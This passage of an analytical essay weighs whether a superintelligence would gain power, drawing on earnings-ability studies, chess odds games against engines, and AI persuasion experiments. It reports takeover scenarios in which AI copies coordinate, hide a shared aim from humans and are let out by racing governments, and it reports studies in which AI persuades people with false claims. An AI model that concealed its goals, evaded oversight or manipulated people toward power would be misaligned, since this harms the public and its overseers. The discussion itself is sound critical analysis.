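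*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems at first to support him. The researchers compared 59,000 Swedish men's cognitive test scores at conscription with their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

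Luck could produce this pattern even if ability always helped. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Denrell and Liu in which early success makes later success more likely. Very able people do well in the model, but they are rare. Moderately able people are common enough that those with a lucky start outnumber the very able among the most successful. Average ability can then fall at the very top, even though anyone would still do better with more ability.

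The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden, or to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with similar Finnish records and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average test score at the 80th percentile, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. He also asked how much men at each level of ability went on to earn, which is closer to what people want to know about AI. Earnings kept rising with ability, and more steeply at the top, so the returns to ability were increasing, at least within the range that the test measures.

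Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. He suggested that the two countries might separate wages from investment income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden might have tried less hard on the test. He later extended the work to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. Cowen (2024) reported in *IQ matters more at the very top* that the top 1% of earners in both countries scored about one standard deviation above median earners.

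That is close to the Swedish figure, so the studies differ more on the shape of the curve than on how able top earners are. In all three countries, top earners are well above average in ability, but most are not exceptional. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a further finding from Finland and Norway that almost no top earners have the lowest cognitive scores, while some men with high scores earn very little. This again suggests that ability is almost necessary for high earnings but far from sufficient.

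Pay is an imperfect measure of power. A surgeon may earn more than a member of parliament, who helps write the laws that hospitals follow.

### Range restriction

Comparisons among people who have already succeeded can also mislead because of what statisticians call range restriction. When everyone in a group has nearly the same amount of a trait, that trait cannot explain much of the difference between them, even if they needed it to join the group.

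Suppose people score from 1 to 10 on an ability test, with equal numbers at each score. Their success is their ability score plus a number for everything else, such as charm, allies and luck. That number is −3, 0 or +3, each equally likely and unrelated to ability. Correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Across the whole population, the correlation between ability and success is 0.76.

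Now suppose that a company hires only people who score 9 or 10 on ability. Their abilities differ by at most one point, while everything else can differ by six, so the correlation among them falls to 0.20. An extra point of ability still adds exactly one point of success, and the company hired nobody who scored 5, but someone who studied only this company might decide that ability hardly matters there.

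The same thing happens when people compare presidents with each other, or successful founders. Charm and luck seem to decide everything because nearly everyone in the group had already passed some test of ability. The Linköping University (2023) summary of the Swedish earnings study reports that differences in prestige among doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament had no relation to cognitive ability. Range restriction would help produce that result, since all of these jobs demand a fair amount of ability.

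Grace considers a related objection, that humans are so similar in ability that comparing them reveals little about what intelligence can do. She answers with chess ratings, where the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points, while an amateur and someone who moves at random may differ by anywhere from 400 to 2,800. This suggests that humans differ a great deal, so if intelligence were an overwhelming advantage, its effects should be visible among them.

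Her answer works better for the general population than for the powerful, who are a selected group. It also makes the study of Swedish executives harder to reconcile with the view that intelligence dominates every other advantage. Adams and colleagues included almost all men of the right age, at every level of ability, so range restriction cannot explain why personality counted nearly twice as much as cognitive ability in deciding who became a chief executive.

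## The case that a superintelligence would gain power anyway

People who expect a superintelligence to gain power can accept all the Swedish evidence on executives and politicians. They object that it only compares humans with each other, and that a superintelligence would differ from us far more than any two people differ.

### Lions and Einstein

Alexander made this argument five years before the recall, in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction to the dangers of very advanced AI. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people hunt them, keep them in zoos and have pushed them close to extinction. He attributes this human advantage entirely to intelligence. Lions cannot respond to human plans because they cannot understand them, and he worries that a superintelligence would have the same advantage over us.

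Alexander thinks the differences in intelligence between humans are small, and he illustrates this with a made-up scale that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, a "village idiot" at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. He reasons that evolution took about fifty million years and major changes to the brain to get from the first ratlike animals to chimpanzees, but about five million years and much smaller changes to get from chimpanzees to humans. He attributes the difference between an average person and Einstein to ordinary variation alone. Patel's physicists and politicians all fall within the top ten points of this scale, so comparing them would reveal little about a mind far above 100.

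But the comparison with lions needs a bigger gap than the one Alexander describes. He says that superintelligences will be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot. On his scale that puts them at 110, ten points above Einstein. Einstein did not rule over less intelligent people as people rule over animals, and even the village idiot is thirty points above a chimpanzee. A machine at 130, thirty points above Einstein, would fit the comparison better. In Alexander's illustration AI gains two points a year, so it would reach 110 five years after matching Einstein, and 130 after fifteen. His argument still works for a machine at 130, but not for the first one that outthinks every human.

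Grace objected that humans dominate other animals as a society, not as individuals. Alexander had considered a version of this objection in 2016. He agrees that lions would kill a lone human who had nothing to make tools from, but answers that a superintelligence would start out within human civilization, with technology to use and people to influence. This is a good answer, but it means that a superintelligence would depend largely on people to gain power, as a politician does.

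### Charm as a mental ability

Patel's narrow sense of intelligence leaves out the skills that politicians use on people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, think that stereotypes about nerds mislead people about intelligence. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they complain that films portray clever characters as people who have memorized scientific facts and are bad at romance. They use "intelligence" in the broad sense of general mental competence, for which English has no ordinary word free of that stereotype.

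Alexander makes the same point in the FAQ. He writes that persuasion, though different from proving theorems, is still a skill that a machine could learn. He cites Hitler, who used oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to a cryptography forum and became a multibillionaire. Alexander treats these examples as lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do.

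One person's success doesn't show that others with the same ability would do at least as well, though. Other gifted speakers led parties that never gained power, and other programmers posted clever designs that nobody used. Nakamoto is still the better example for a machine without a body, since he gained his fortune without an office or a staff, and without showing his face. But he needed many strangers to decide that his invention was worth running.

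### A society of copies

Patel argued that power comes from getting many people to work together. A single AI could serve as many workers, because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of it.

Alexander discussed this in April 2025 on Patel's podcast, in the episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. The other guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had led work on AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Patel brought up European explorers who starved in Australia while surrounded by food. Aboriginal Australians knew which plants were safe because their ancestors had spent thousands of years finding out, and newcomers could not learn this in time through intelligence alone.

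Alexander replied that this compares one newcomer with people who had a 50,000-year head start, and that a team of modern botanists could find the edible plants in far less time. He expects a superintelligence to catch up with accumulated knowledge in a similar way, because it would learn more from each example, think faster and divide the work among hundreds of thousands of copies that shared what they learned. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who speeds up his rocket company SpaceX by pressing workers about individual parts. Musk's time is limited, but a separate copy of an AI could work full-time on each of a rocket's 10,000 parts.

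Patel was not convinced by the example, because SpaceX had needed two decades of experiments that failed in unexpected ways, even with some of the most capable people in the world. More attention to each part would not have removed the need to test it. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs would have to learn by doing, but he thought they would need less practice to learn the same amount. He guessed that superintelligences with government support could build a robot economy able to run without people in about a year, while Patel guessed about ten. Until then, the AIs would need people to maintain their computers, so the difference matters a great deal for how long people would keep some control.

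Copies also have to cooperate. Patel doubted that a large number of AIs working throughout the economy could hide a shared aim, since even clever people get caught trying to keep up a false story. Kokotajlo said that people in the scenario find worrying evidence, but in one of its two endings they continue because they are racing China. The same training might give copies the same goals, but copies working for rival companies would also have instructions to compete.

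In a partial concession to Patel, Alexander said that without an arms race the AIs would sit in the data centre until somebody agreed to let them out. But he expects governments to agree quickly, because Washington and Beijing would each fear that the other was about to put its own AIs to work. On this account, the AIs would get much of their power from people with authority, who would hand it over to beat their rivals.

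Alexander was less confident than his co-author, Kokotajlo. He gave about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would lead to catastrophe, while Kokotajlo gave 70%. Alexander explained his lower figure mainly by the possibility that developers will manage to give AI acceptable goals, not by a belief that a superintelligence would be weak. He warned that many of the futures in which people survive could still be bad, for example because a small group rules.

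### The recall on Alexander's scale

Alexander's views on superintelligence are compatible with his judgment that the recall was inconclusive. Everyone who could have run for governor falls near the top of his scale, so the recall would be weak evidence about a mind at 130, whatever it showed about them.

If people miss large opportunities because they have little time to study unusual state elections, an AI with hundreds of thousands of copies could have a copy study each state's election rules. Copying would help the AI notice opportunities more than act on them, since a copy of an AI cannot file as a candidate.

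### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players can measure how much material a difference in skill is worth by having the stronger player give "odds", which means starting without some pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds to test the idea that a much smarter opponent always wins.

titotal is an amateur who estimates their rating at about 1100 on the Elo scale, where every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. Stockfish, the chess engine they played, has an estimated rating of 3549. The gap of 2,449 points implies that titotal would win about one even game in 1.3 million. But when Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it won or drew about fifty games before titotal finally beat it.

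titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible, because an extra queen matters more when fewer other pieces remain. They concluded that at some level of disadvantage a task becomes too hard for any intelligence. An AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity.

These ratings also fit badly with Alexander's scale. titotal is about 1,750 points below the champion Magnus Carlsen, who is about 700 below Stockfish. In chess, then, the range among humans is wider than the gap between the best human and Stockfish. Chess may exaggerate this, because top engines play so well that they have little room to improve.

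Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* found a serious flaw in the experiment. Stockfish chooses the best move against an opponent who will reply perfectly. A player who starts without a queen would lose to perfect replies, so they should set traps that a human might fall into.

Volunteers working with the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have since built versions that do this. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and a fellow developer, explains that one network trains by playing hundreds of thousands of games with a piece missing, always against a network that imitates human players. The first network learns which mistakes people tend to make and looks for positions where they are likely to make them.

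This training made a large difference. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) recounts two matches in which Leela Chess Zero played without a knight. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara comfortably beat a version without the training. That December, a version with it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, later lost to Leela at both knight and rook odds, as Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

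The developers then tried a larger handicap, in which the engine played without its queen and its opponent without one knight. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), they report that grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slower time limit. Only Jeffery Xiong won more games than he lost overall, despite a losing record on his first day.

| Engine's handicap | Human opponent | Human's time per game | Score (engine–human) |
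|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara | Fast games | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Fast games | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| Rook | Masters and strong club players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

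*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by the engine's developers, describes games slow enough for people to think carefully. The engine still won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook and lost five, but it played about 600 rating points worse than in fast games. People with time to check for traps gave away much less of their advantage.

titotal's broader point survives in a weaker form. The right handicap depends on how well the machine understands its opponent, and it is larger than the first experiment suggested, but it exists. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela when it had neither bishops nor knights, after about nine attempts.

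Chess tests almost nothing but judgment. The players already know the goal, the rules and that they are in a game, and they act only by moving pieces. An extra queen helps because it belongs entirely to one side, whereas humanity's armies, factories and money belong to governments and companies that compete with each other. Some could side with the superintelligence, or lend it resources to use against a rival, as the two governments do in Alexander and Kokotajlo's scenario. titotal agrees that secrets and defections would favour the more intelligent side.

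One LessWrong commenter thought existing governments would be fairly easy to overthrow. Another replied that societies, unlike chess players, can rewrite the rules when they are losing.

### What prediction is worth

Alexander's post asked about predicting things accurately, and the stock market is already a superhuman predictor of a kind. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as an example of something smarter than any individual human at something other than a narrow game. If a hedge fund learns that Nintendo has a popular product, it buys shares until the price reflects the news. Prices therefore combine what many traders know, and very few people can reliably predict tomorrow's price of a widely traded share better than the market does.

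Yet the stock market's good forecasts don't make anyone obey it. They are public, and useful only to people with the means to act on them. Similarly, Paffrath's public market price drew no prominent Democrat into the recall race.

Private foresight can pay better. Yudkowsky and Soares say some of their friends made good money by predicting how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices before other investors did. But the profit from a correct forecast depends on how much the forecaster can stake and how wrong everyone else is, and betting against Paffrath could earn at most about $37. An AI that forecast better than any market could make its owners rich, but this skill would give the AI itself power only if it had some control over the money.

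### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments on persuasion come closer to the part of politics that Patel thought machines would find hard. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive commercial model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved their ratings about 12 points further than those of a control group. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

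These results partly address Patel's doubt that training on other tasks produces social skill. When open models of different sizes got the same training in ordinary conversation, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points of persuasion, so some persuasiveness does come with general ability. Among commercial models, however, size made no reliable difference, and two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. How a company trains its model after the initial stage seems to matter more than the model's size.

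That study did not compare the models with the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare and to win. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Coaching from a tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have written narrowed the gap but did not close it.

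AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give away money. The fundraisers and an AI each asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

The AI had the advantage because it supplied more factual claims, a less impressive method than that of the charming manipulator in Alexander's FAQ. People were about as likely to be moved by false claims as by true ones. The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

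The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months.

These experiments measure only part of acting, one of the three abilities in the recall, because the researchers chose the subject, found the listeners and paid them to stay. At the 2026 study's median of 14 minutes per conversation, one person working full-time would need about 1,500 years to speak to each of the 12.8 million people who voted on removing Newsom. Copies of an AI could do it in a day, but only if all those people were willing to talk to them.

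Willing listeners may also care whether an AI is politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. That supports Patel's emphasis on trust, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-written has not so far made it less persuasive.

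They also warn that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in the companies that build it, because those companies can decide which positions their models argue for. A superintelligence would gain power from its own persuasiveness only if it could choose those positions itself.
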